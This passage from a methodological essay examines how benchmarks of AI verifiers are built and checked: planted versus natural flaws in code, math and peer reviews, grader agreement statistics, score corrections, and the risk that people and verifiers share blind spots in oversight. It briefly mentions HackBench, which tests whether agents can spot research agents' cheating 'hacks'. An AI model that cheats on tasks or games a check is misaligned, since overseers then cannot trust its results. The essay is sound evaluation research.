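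The ranking of the five models also changed, with a rank correlation of just 0.3. Minimax M2.7 came second on the planted bugs and last on the real changes. But scores on the real changes ranged only from 0.007 to 0.066, so noise in the labels could easily explain the order there. Haiku 4.5 still beat the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the real changes and on the changes with human comments, as it had on the planted bugs.

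### How the errors themselves differ

Benchmark scores mix the effect of planting with the effects of length, topic and labelling. Some researchers have instead compared the errors directly.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* that models' programming errors cluster tightly, while human errors are widely scattered. They studied test suites, not models that read code. Suites built mainly from model-generated data missed human-written bugs much more often than model-written ones. Giving a model both correct and incorrect human solutions when it wrote the tests raised the detection rate by almost 10%. The model errors may look more clustered than they should if they came from only a few models and the human errors came from many programmers.

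If inserters have the same tendency, a benchmark of model-written flaws will contain too few of the mistakes that only people make. How much that matters depends on whose work the verifier will check. It matters for a journal that needs to find human errors. It matters less for a company that reviews AI-written code, because the tight clusters are realistic for models' errors.

In *BugPilot* (2025), Sonwane, White and colleagues compared deliberate and accidental bugs written by the same agent, which was based on Claude Sonnet 4 and had access to 128 software projects. In one condition, they told it to introduce a subtle bug. In the other, they told it to add a feature without breaking anything, and recorded a bug whenever an existing test failed. If the tests still passed, the agent had to keep changing the code until one failed, so the accidental bugs are semi-natural in Belikova and Rykov's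 terms. Three models then tried to repair the bugs. The table also includes bugs in human-written code from an earlier dataset, whose builders recovered them by undoing changes in projects' histories.

| Origin of the bug | Claude Sonnet 4 repairs | GPT-5 repairs | GPT-4o repairs | Average length of the change, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, deliberate | 54.6% | 67.8% | 13.4% | 435 |
| Agent, accidental | 41.4% | 53.4% | 18.5% | 4,376 |
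| Human-written code | 63.5% | 68.7% | 32.8% | 353 |

The accidental bugs were harder than the deliberate ones for the two stronger models, Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, but easier for GPT-4o. They also came with changes ten times as long, which alone could explain the difficulty. The difficulty also doesn't show that accidental bugs are more realistic, since Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 repaired human bugs at a rate closer to their rate for deliberate bugs than for accidental ones.

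Sonwane and colleagues have better evidence on the kinds of bug. Their accidental bugs fell into categories in roughly the same proportions as human ones, while most of their deliberate bugs involved inconsistent records of a program's state or data that two parts of the program shared by mistake. However, the prompt for deliberate bugs had suggested several such mistakes, including modifying shared objects and polluting global variables, and had required a bug that someone would need a debugger to find. The narrow range may therefore come from the prompt rather than from planting itself, in which case a benchmark builder could widen it by changing the prompt.

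The researchers also used successful repairs to train other models. Repairs of accidental bugs raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a standard set of real bugs from 49.9% to 51.9%, while repairs of deliberate bugs left it unchanged. But training on repairs of accidental bugs didn't help a smaller model, whose score went from 41.1% to 40.4%. All these results concern repair, which requires more than noticing that something is wrong.

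### When planted errors match the natural ones exactly

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether planted flaws that cover the same mistakes as natural ones can teach models to correct their own mistakes. They used two simple tasks, four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They studied the mistakes that models made, wrote a program to imitate them, and put the imitations into a fifth of the worked solutions in a training set. After each planted error, they added a statement that there had been a mistake, followed by the correct step. They then trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on these solutions.

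The researchers cut off a solution right after its first error and checked whether the trained model recognised the mistake. The error came either from the program or from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Recognition of planted errors | Recognition of natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
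| Qwen2.5-Math, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The planted errors were not unrealistic. For each of 100 natural multiplication errors, Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 planted errors at the same step. Depending on the model, between 95% and 99% of the natural errors appeared among them, digit for digit. Gemma had the highest coverage, at 99%, and still recognised only a fifth of its natural errors. (They didn't measure coverage for Sudoku, where the largest drop occurred.)

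Where the errors occur probably explains the difference. The program put errors in random places, where the model would usually have calculated correctly. A natural error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong, so when the model checks that step, it is likely to make the same mistake again and miss the error. Qwen's behaviour supports this. It corrected 99% of the planted multiplication errors but only 40% of the natural ones, and in a quarter of its failures on natural errors it repeated the original mistake.

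This is an extreme case of error correlation, because the model that made the error and the verifier are almost the same. Planted flaws may therefore be especially misleading about how well models review their own work. A verifier from another family would be less likely to repeat the mistake. The models were tiny by current standards, so the size of the drop may not carry over to larger ones.

Wu and colleagues also tried having a language model write the errors, but it often flagged its own mistakes or produced errors that no one would make by accident. These early attempts show that building a realistic inserter takes some work, though FLAWS has a check that removes flaws that reveal themselves.

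### Evidence that skill carries over

HalluPeer, the benchmark of false statements in peer reviews, provides more encouraging evidence. Lin and colleagues built it by having a model rewrite single sentences in human reviews to misreport the paper, for instance by changing a number or claiming a comparison is missing. They trained a detector based on Qwen3-32B only on planted errors in reviews for one conference, then tested it on 1,161 unaltered reviews from another, in which people had found 20 false statements. The detector found all 20, with a false alarm rate of 22.1%.

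With only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 83% to 100%. On planted errors from the first conference, the same kind of detector had a recall of 88% and a false alarm rate of about 10%. It flagged natural reviews more often, but its balanced accuracy was 89% on both the planted and the natural errors, so its ability to tell sound reviews from flawed ones hardly changed.

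The extra alarms would matter in practice. If the 20 errors are in 20 different reviews, the detector also flagged about 250 sound ones, and only about one warning in fourteen was right. Lin and colleagues found that some false alarms came from reviewers who quoted exaggerated claims in the paper under review. Others may have arisen because the team kept only sound reviews whose main points closely matched the conference's final summary of the paper, so the detector trained on cleaner reviews than those in the test. Some false alarms could also be real errors that the labellers missed, in which case the true recall may be lower than 100%.

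The detector's scores on planted errors hardly changed when it moved between the two conferences or when the inserters were unseen. But all the planted errors came from the same list of error types, and Lin and colleagues warn that natural errors may involve more complicated failures of reasoning than a one-sentence edit can imitate.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reported an earlier case of transfer. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code, using bugs that contractors had inserted by hand. On code with natural model errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. This result measures preference rather than recall, but it suggests that training on planted bugs taught the model something useful about real ones.

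These results don't necessarily conflict with the failure that Wu and colleagues found. Their models checked their own calculations, whereas the HalluPeer detector checked human-written reviews against the papers themselves. With outside evidence, a verifier can notice an error that seemed plausible to its author. The HalluPeer detector was also more than twenty times as large.

### Benchmarks of natural flaws and their costs

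A benchmark builder who is unsure whether planted flaws stand in for natural ones can collect natural ones instead. *Hard2Verify* had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions, and kept 200 of their solutions. Experts then graded all 1,860 steps using written instructions and the official solutions. Each solution went through three rounds of review, and the experts marked 780 steps as wrong.

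The work took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. The 780 errors include steps that the experts marked as wrong because they followed from an earlier mistake. The benchmark contains at most 200 first mistakes, since each solution can have only one.

A verifier's performance on natural flaws in one field also doesn't predict its performance on those in another. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56% on Hard2Verify, where its two reported scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only 14% of the wrong ones. In RTLReviewBench, the same model caught 98% of the faulty modules but rejected most of the correct ones. The differences in tasks and prompts evidently changed the verifier's strictness far more than the switch from mutants to real bugs changed recall in Mahmud's comparison.

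SPOT, by Guijin Son and colleagues, is a collection of errors serious enough to lead to the correction or retraction of a published paper. This makes its labels more trustworthy than automatic ones, but with only 91 errors, a recall near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Builders of planted-flaw benchmarks can reduce this margin by generating more items, while builders of natural ones have to wait for more errors to be found.

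Natural examples may be especially valuable when the flaw is a form of cheating, since a model told to cheat might do it differently from one that cheats unprompted. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) introduce HackBench, which tests whether AI research agents can locate such "hacks", and report that current agents can't locate them well enough.

The same paper illustrates another risk of using real errors: verifiers may have been trained on them. In a separate experiment, an AI agent built benchmarks for other agents, and a model reviewed the results. It flagged two tasks for using well-known programming bugs. In one, the code failed to reset a model's gradients between training steps, a mistake programmers have discussed at length online. The tested models scored close to the maximum. RTLReviewBench may have a similar problem, because most of its designs come from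 a public collection that could be in the verifiers' training data. Mahmud notes that models scored higher on these designs than on newer ones, though the newer designs also differ in size.

Collections of natural flaws also leave out errors that nobody has noticed. This works like a confirmation filter with people as the validator. Suppose that people have noticed 30% of the errors in a set of papers, that a verifier would find 60% of all the errors, and that the correlation between what it finds and what people notice is 0.2. Its recall on the noticed errors is then

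0.6 + 0.2 × √(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 75%.

Peer review has the opposite effect because it removes some of the easier errors before publication. Hard2Verify avoids both kinds of selection because its experts graded every step of the solutions, whether or not anyone suspected a mistake there.

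## Human agreement as the test of validity

To show that their items and grades are trustworthy, builders of planted-flaw benchmarks usually report how often people agree with the models that built or graded the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered evidence that they measure what they are supposed to measure. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

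People can check whether a planted flaw is real and whether the grader correctly decided that a verifier found it. Passing one check is not evidence of passing the other. The grader only compares the verifier's answer with the answer key, so its decisions could match people's perfectly even if half of the flaws in the key were not real.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two judges give the same label. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), a study of question answering about meetings, cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. It presents this as a sign that model judges can stand in for people reasonably well.

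However, raw agreement depends on how common each label is. If two judges each flag 5% of items at random, they still agree on about 90% of them, because both usually say "sound". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If one judge flags a share *a* of the items and the other flags a share *b*, then *p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

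Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if someone pooled all the labels and paired them at random. Alpha also works with more than two judges, missing labels and ordered scales. For two judges who flag items at similar rates, it is almost the same as kappa.

In the table below, a person and a model label 100 items in each of two benchmarks.

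| | Flaws are rare | Flaws are common |
|---|---|---|
| Both call the item sound | 91 | 46 |
| Only the person calls it flawed | 4 | 4 |
| Only the model calls it flawed | 4 | 4 |
| Both call it flawed | 1 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Share of the person's flaws that the model finds | 20% | 92% |

Raw agreement is 92% in both cases, but when flaws are rare, the model finds only one of the five flaws that the person found. The four counts are more useful than any single statistic because a reader can calculate the other statistics from them.

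Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader's raw agreement with the truth guarantees little about the scores it produces. If the grader agrees with the truth on a share *r* of cases, a verifier's measured score can be wrong by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. Two verifiers can therefore be ranked in the wrong order unless their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is 10 percentage points for a grader with 95% agreement. They also prove that agreement can be arbitrarily close to 100% while the grader's verdicts have no correlation with the truth.

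### The human checks in FLAWS

Xi and colleagues checked both the inserted errors and the grades. To check the errors, annotators reviewed one inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro and one inserted by GPT 5 in each of 59 papers. They judged 53 of Gemini's errors (90%) and 57 of GPT 5's (97%) to be valid. The invalid ones restated an assumption, reframed a simplification or pointed out a limitation that the paper already had. With samples this small, the 95% confidence intervals are about 80% to 95% for Gemini and 88% to 99% for GPT 5.

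In a closer check of 29 of these papers, chosen at random, two annotators independently examined each paper, and both accepted all 29 of Gemini's errors. The first check had found six of Gemini's errors invalid. If those verdicts still held, all six must have been in the other 30 papers, a split that a random draw would produce only about once in 76 times. The split may have been chance, or the annotators may have been more lenient the second time.

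The annotators then judged whether each of the five verifiers had found each valid error, which gave 285 cases. They agreed with each other on 253, for an alpha of 0.73. Xi and colleagues set the other 32 aside and compared the automatic grader with the annotators on the rest.

| Annotators' verdict | Cases | Grader says found | Grader says missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say found | 63 | 62 | 1 |
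| Both say missed | 190 | 6 | 184 |
| They disagree | 32 | Not compared | Not compared |

On the 253 agreed cases, the alpha between the grader and the annotators was 0.93. This is much higher than the alpha among the annotators themselves, but the two figures aren't comparable because the higher one leaves out every case that people found debatable.

The published counts allow a fairer comparison. In the 32 cases where the annotators disagreed, the grader must have matched exactly one of them, so each case counts as half an agreement. On average, the grader agreed with a single annotator on (246 + 16) / 285, or 92%, of all cases, while the annotators agreed with each other on 89%. The corresponding alpha is about 0.80, whichever annotator the grader matched in each of the disputed cases. By this measure, the grader is about as reliable as another trained annotator. This is good evidence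 for the grader, though weaker than 0.93 suggests.

The disagreements also limit how precisely anyone can know the true score. In a third of the 95 cases that at least one annotator counted as found, the other disagreed. Depending on who was right, the five verifiers together found between 22% and 33% of the errors in this sample.

### Correcting a score for the grader's mistakes

A builder who knows how often a grader is wrong can correct the score with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to model judges.

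Let θ be the share of flaws that a verifier really finds and *p* the share for which the grader gives credit. The grader's sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of real finds that it credits. Its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of misses that it correctly marks as misses. Credit comes either from real finds or from misses that the grader wrongly accepts, so

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

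θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

In FLAWS, *q*₁ is 62/63, or 0.984, and *q*₀ is 184/190, or 0.968. GPT 5's observed score of 39.1% becomes

(0.391 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.968 + 0.984 − 1) ≈ 37.7%.

The corrected score is uncertain both because the benchmark is finite and because people checked only some of the grades. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²,

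where *n* is the number of graded items and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of misses and finds that people checked. With their adjustments for small samples, the 95% interval for GPT 5 runs from about 34% to 43%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the checked cases involve only 57 different planted errors.

The correction assumes that the grader's error rates on the 253 agreed cases carry over to the whole benchmark. They may not, since the grader probably makes most of its mistakes on unclear cases. Xi and colleagues set no cases aside in an earlier trial, which they used to choose the grading rule. In that trial, the grader had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.88 on 190 cases from other papers. With these rates, GPT 5's corrected score is about 35%. Low scores change much more. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's falls from 19.8% to about 10%.

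The rates may also differ between verifiers. GPT 5 typically returned nine excerpts per paper and Gemini 2.5 Pro four. Each additional excerpt is another chance for an accidental match, so the grader probably counts more of GPT 5's misses as correct.

Suppose verifier A finds 30% of the flaws and verifier B finds 32%. The grader's sensitivity is 0.98 for both, but its specificity is 0.94 for A, which returns more excerpts, and 0.98 for B. The raw scores are then 33.6% for A and 32.7% for B. Correcting both with the average specificity of 0.96 gives 31.5% and 30.6%, so A still ranks first even though it finds fewer flaws. Ranking them correctly requires correcting each verifier's score with the grader's error rates for that verifier.

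Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two model judges graded answers to exam questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler measured each judge's quality by Youden's J, the denominator of the correction, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. In one comparison, correcting with shared error rates gave a confidently negative difference between the two graded models when the true difference was positive.

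A low J also makes the correction unstable, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. Fiedler cites two results from epidemiology. Greiner showed in 2003 that the corrected estimate can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one. Lang and Reiczigel showed in 2014 that its variance grows in proportion to 1/J². Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model under test. For FLAWS, this would require enough human checks to estimate five pairs of error rates.

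### When people miss the same flaws

All these corrections measure the grader against people and do not remove people's own mistakes. Lee and colleagues say that they treat human evaluation as the truth. Those mistakes matter most when people supply the answer key, for instance by searching real work for natural flaws.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 flawed and 1,000 sound items. People miss 30% of the flaws but never call a sound item flawed. A verifier has a true recall of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.6 with people's. By the earlier formula for correlated misses, its measured recall is

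0.70 + 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.7) = 0.88.

| | Verifier flags it | Verifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, and people notice | 616 | 84 |
| Flawed, but people call it sound | 84 | 216 |
| Sound | 50 | 950 |

The builder sees only the combined totals of the last two rows. The human labels make the verifier's false alarm rate look like 10%, because 84 of its 134 apparent false alarms are real flaws. The 216 flaws that the verifier and the human labelers both miss count as agreement. Raw agreement is 89% and kappa is 0.76, which most builders would find reassuring.

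If the verifier's misses were unrelated to people's, its measured recall would match its true recall of 70%, but its agreement with people would fall to 77% and its apparent false alarm rate would rise to 20%. Yet it would be more useful to those people, because together they would find 910 of the 1,000 flaws, compared with 784 when the misses are correlated. Choosing a verifier for its agreement with people can therefore mean choosing the one that finds the fewest of the flaws people miss.

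Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect reference standard, an older test that makes mistakes. If the new test detects patients whom the older one misses, those patients count as false alarms. If both tests miss the same patients, perhaps those in the early stages of disease, the new test looks more sensitive than it is.

More data of the same kind can't solve this. When one group of patients takes two diagnostic tests, the results form a two-by-two table with three independent numbers. Even if the tests' errors are unrelated, there are five unknowns: how common the disease is, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Allowing for correlated errors adds two more. A table of human and model labels has the same limitation, so it can't show whether people and the model share blind spots. Finding out requires outside knowledge, such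 as an independent way to establish which items are flawed.

Imperfect labels can even reverse a ranking when the verifiers are more accurate than the people who wrote the labels. Suppose people correctly label 90% of items as sound or flawed. Verifier A is right on all of those plus another 2% of the items, and verifier B is right on all of those plus another 6%. A agrees with the human labels on 98% of items because it repeats most of the human mistakes, while B, which is more accurate, agrees on only 94%. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when every model under test is right wherever the judge is right. They mainly discuss model judges, but note that their results also apply to human labels that are sometimes wrong.

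Labels presented as human judgments may also come partly from models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code samples used as ground truth. A model calibrated on those experts labelled the other 39, and all the models in the study came from one family. Much of the reported agreement is therefore between models.

### Easy items and hard ones

Overall agreement can also be high when agreement on hard items is low. If a grader agrees with people on 98% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, and four-fifths of the items are easy, overall agreement is about 90%. A benchmark builder who then filters for difficulty may keep mostly hard items, where agreement is only 60%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluations can become biased or unstable when a judge performs unevenly across the test, and proposes estimating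 error rates separately for different groups of items.

This is a serious problem for oversight because people most need an AI verifier for work they can't judge unaided. Agreement is informative on work they can judge, but they need the verifier less there. On harder work, high agreement could mean that the people and the verifier are both right or that both have missed the same things. Even ordinary peer review may be hard enough for this to matter, since Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended accepting the papers.

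### Checking a flaw with the answer in hand

People can check a planted flaw without finding it themselves. The builder can tell an expert where the edit is and why it should be wrong, and give the expert time to redo a calculation or run code. An expert who would have overlooked the altered formula in the collusion paper could still confirm the error once someone pointed it out.

The relevant miss rate is therefore the share of real flaws that experts reject after seeing the explanation, which should be far lower than the share they would overlook on their own. If experts confirm 95% of real flaws, a verifier with a true recall of 70% can have a measured recall of at most 0.70/0.95, or 74%, on the confirmed flaws, however similar its mistakes are to the experts'. Its measured recall was 88% in the earlier example, where people had to find the flaws themselves.

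But an explanation can also persuade an expert to accept a flaw that isn't real, as may have happened in the Tampered ML audit. The inserter writes the explanation to argue that its edit did damage, and the annotator only has to find that argument plausible. Xi and colleagues don't report asking annotators for any verdict before showing them the intended error, so the effect of the explanations on the verdicts in FLAWS is unknown.

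The Rogan-Gladen formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose annotators accept every real flaw, but also accept half of the harmless edits that come with a convincing explanation. An observed validity of 90%, as for Gemini's errors, then corresponds to a true validity of

(0.90 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.5 + 1 − 1) = 80%.

For GPT 5's errors, 97% would become about 93%. One half is an assumption, but a benchmark builder could measure the actual rate by mixing in harmless edits paired with false explanations and counting how many the annotators accept.

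Showing experts the answer helps only with flaws that someone has recorded. It doesn't reveal the other errors in a paper or establish that an unaltered paper is sound. It also requires an explanation the expert can follow. If a flaw depends on reasoning that no available expert can check, confirmation fails for the same reason that unaided review does.

### Tests for replacing human annotators

Once a builder has some human labels, the next decision is whether a model can supply the rest. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items. Each annotator sits out in turn. On every item, the test compares how well the model and the absent annotator match the remaining annotators. Let ρ_M be the share of items on which the model matches them at least as well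 as the absent annotator does, and let ρ_H be the share on which the absent annotator matches them at least as well as the model does. The model beats that annotator if

ρ_M > ρ_H − ε

by a statistically significant margin. It passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests.

The allowance ε accounts for a model being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. A model can still pass if it does at least as well as an expert on 75% of items while the expert does at least as well as the model on 85%. The test is therefore most lenient when the people are most skilled, which is reasonable as a trade-off between cost and quality but not as a standard of accuracy.

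Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons from the same work as the widely cited 80% agreement figure. The experiment used only 120 MT-Bench items, so the test may have lacked the statistical power to show that a model was good enough.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove the requirement that the same people label every item. Their test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether alpha falls by more than an allowed margin, which by default lets disagreement grow by 10%. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. The results depended heavily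 on the task, so a model that passes on one kind of judgement still needs to be tested on others. None of the datasets involves finding errors in technical work.

One dataset, of simple images, has independent correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test's results were correct. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, but the average person was right on 94% of these images, so there were few human mistakes for a model to share.

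Neither test can detect mistakes that a model shares with people. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the best possible judge under their measure always gives the annotators' majority answer. If most annotators overlook a flaw, a model scores best by overlooking it too. Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own test. FLAWS couldn't use either test with its existing labels, because only two people judged each case.

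A builder can also combine the two kinds of label. The model labels everything, people label a random sample, and the builder uses the sample to estimate the model's average error and subtracts it. Dorner and colleagues prove that, compared with using human labels alone, this can stretch a given number of them by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the model's verdicts and the true ones. They also prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model under test is. In that case, 100 human labels and any number of model labels are worth at most 200 human labels. In their experiments on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, larger savings were rare and appeared mainly when a strong model judged a much weaker one.

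The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task itself, as it is for a grader with an answer key. In FLAWS, the correlation on the 253 agreed cases was 0.93, which would allow about a sevenfold saving. In the earlier trial, which kept the unclear cases, the correlation was only 0.71, which would allow about a twofold saving.

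## Designing a benchmark that does not depend on one model

Checking every item by hand is expensive, so builders will probably keep using models for much of the work. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 31.2% include model-generated items. Some builders have responded directly to the charge of circularity. The three benchmarks below test question answering rather than error detection, but a builder of planted-flaw benchmarks could offer the same defences.

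### Three defences and their premises

Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed defence in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini wrote the benchmark's 57,750 engineering questions and their reference answers. No person verified the reference answers. Seven models answered a sample of more than 5,000 questions, and three other models graded each response from 1 to 5 against the reference answer.

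Naser and colleagues' argument that mistakes in the reference answers affect all models equally, and so leave the ranking intact, holds only if every model is equally likely to repeat a given mistake. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong and the graders reward whatever matches them, a model that repeats 60% of the mistakes gains 3 percentage points from these items, while one that repeats 20% gains 1 point. In the SILENCER experiments, wrong reference answers were the largest source of models' advantage on their own tests.

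Naser and colleagues also argue that the models in the different roles "share no training pipeline". But OpenAI made the model that wrote the reference answers (GPT-5 Mini), the model that spot-checked a tenth of them (GPT-5.1), one of the three graders (GPT-4.1 Mini) and the model that ranked first (GPT-5). Each of the other two graders was also related to a model it graded. GPT-5 may well deserve its lead, since the ranking was the same with each grader. However, all three graders read the same reference answers, so their agreement can't show whether GPT-5 gained by resembling GPT-5 Mini.

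The rest of the defence relies on agreement among the three strongest models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. All three scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the questions. Naser and colleagues infer that these reference answers are sound, because at least one strong model would have departed from a wrong answer and lost marks. This assumes that strong models rarely make the same mistake, yet all nine models in Kohli's study were wrong on about 5% of the items.

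The strong models scored 3 or less on only 1.7% of the questions, and Naser and colleagues treat this as a limit on the share of wrong reference answers. But the test detects a wrong answer only when the strong models disagree with it. If 5% of the answers were wrong and the strong models repeated two-thirds of the mistakes, the test would flag about 1.7%. Some of the flagged questions may also be hard questions with correct answers. The figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit. Naser and colleagues plan to have experts check a sample.

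*TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles more carefully. The system writes questions about data recorded over time, such as heart recordings and share prices. Claude Sonnet 4 writes the question templates, and the researchers left Anthropic's models out of the test. GPT-4o validates the templates, but it checks only whether a question is relevant, needs the data and is unambiguous. This restriction limits the influence of GPT-4o's blind spots, but it also means that no one checks whether the answers are right.

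One of their published templates is a question about whether a share price shows strong momentum or signs of weakness. A program calculates a score from the consistency of the daily changes, the length of the streaks and the overall return, and a score of at least 0.7 is one of the conditions for "strong". The program applies this rule exactly, but a model chose the weights and the threshold, and an analyst could reasonably choose others.

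GPT-4o also takes the test and helps to filter it. The system drops a template if the weaker GPT-4o mini beats GPT-4o on three sample questions. This removes question types on which GPT-4o is unusually weak, which favours GPT-4o and any model with similar strengths, although Gwiazda and colleagues say that the filter doesn't affect the ranking. It also removes many templates by chance. If both models answer 45% of a template's questions correctly and their results are independent, GPT-4o mini will score higher on the three questions about a third of the time. GPT-4o came only fifth of the six models tested, so it can't have gained much from the filter.

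*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on people instead. Its questions about research papers come from exchanges between peer reviewers and authors. Two models, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3, each rewrote every exchange as a question and answer. For the validation and test sets, annotators then chose the better version or wrote their own, and reviewers checked the result.

People wrote 65.5% of the revised answers but only 18.7% of the revised questions. This division is sensible because a wrong answer in the key does more damage than a model's phrasing of a question, and the original answers came from the papers' own authors. Newer GLM and DeepSeek models scored 53.0 and 56.9 out of 100, well behind GPT-5's 68.2, so there is no sign of a large advantage for them. However, annotating the 15,682 items in these two sets would take about 1,400 hours at five to six minutes per item.

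### Separating roles and rotating inserters

A builder can start by choosing the inserter, validator, grader and verifiers from different companies. This prevents a model from directly influencing its own score. However, the ranking must then exclude any company whose models helped build the benchmark, which is a serious loss when only a few companies make the strongest models. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, so this separation leaves most of the correlation between their errors.

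A builder can avoid excluding any model by rotating which one inserts the flaws. Models from several companies each insert a share of the flaws, every verifier takes the whole test, and the builder publishes recall for each pair of inserter and verifier. The ranking omits each verifier's results on flaws it inserted, and preferably also its results on flaws inserted by other models from the same company. SILENCER's pooling instead keeps each model's own items in its score, which reduces the model's advantage from them but does not remove it.

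However, averaging the remaining results would be unfair. In this example, the three verifiers are equally good, but A's flaws are the easiest and C's are the hardest.

| Verifier | Recall on A's flaws | Recall on B's flaws | Recall on C's flaws | Average without own flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left out | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| B | 60% | Left out | 40% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 50% | Left out | 55% |

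C seems the best verifier only because its average leaves out the hardest flaws. To avoid this, the builder can compare A and B only on C's flaws, where they tie at 40%. Alternatively, the builder can use a statistical model to jointly estimate the difficulty of each inserter's flaws and the ability of each verifier.

The builder should still publish the omitted results separately, because they measure the item advantage. If A finds 70% of its own flaws while B and C find 60% of them, A's advantage is about 10 points. This comparison is valid only if no model has filtered the flaws for difficulty first.

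Rotating the models that insert flaws requires a tested set of instructions for each model and leaves fewer flaws per model. With 500 flaws split evenly among three models, a recall near 50% on the flaws from one model has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Rotation also can't correct for habits that all the models share.

### Checking flaws without a model

In some fields, a program can do the validator's work. A simulator can run a circuit before and after the edit, and a test suite can do the same for software. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The builder keeps an item if the original passes and the altered version fails. Once the checker exists, adding an item takes little work, and the item's label doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

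Gwiazda and colleagues used a related method in an earlier, hand-built exam. Experts helped write more than 100 question templates, and each answer option has its own program that generates data for which that option is true. A benchmark builder could adapt this method to flaws in data analysis. They would simulate data with a known effect, then run both the original and the altered analysis on it. The flaw is real if the altered analysis recovers the effect less reliably.

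A mechanical check can still produce wrong labels, as happened with some correct circuit modules in RTLReviewBench. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. Such mistakes usually lower every verifier's score instead of favouring one model family. This no longer holds if a model writes the tests, because its misunderstandings can then enter the answer key, as with the share-price rule.

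Programs can't check for many flaws in research designs. For example, no program can decide in general whether a comparison between two methods is fair, so benchmark builders still need people to judge such flaws.

### Natural flaws and an audit by difficulty

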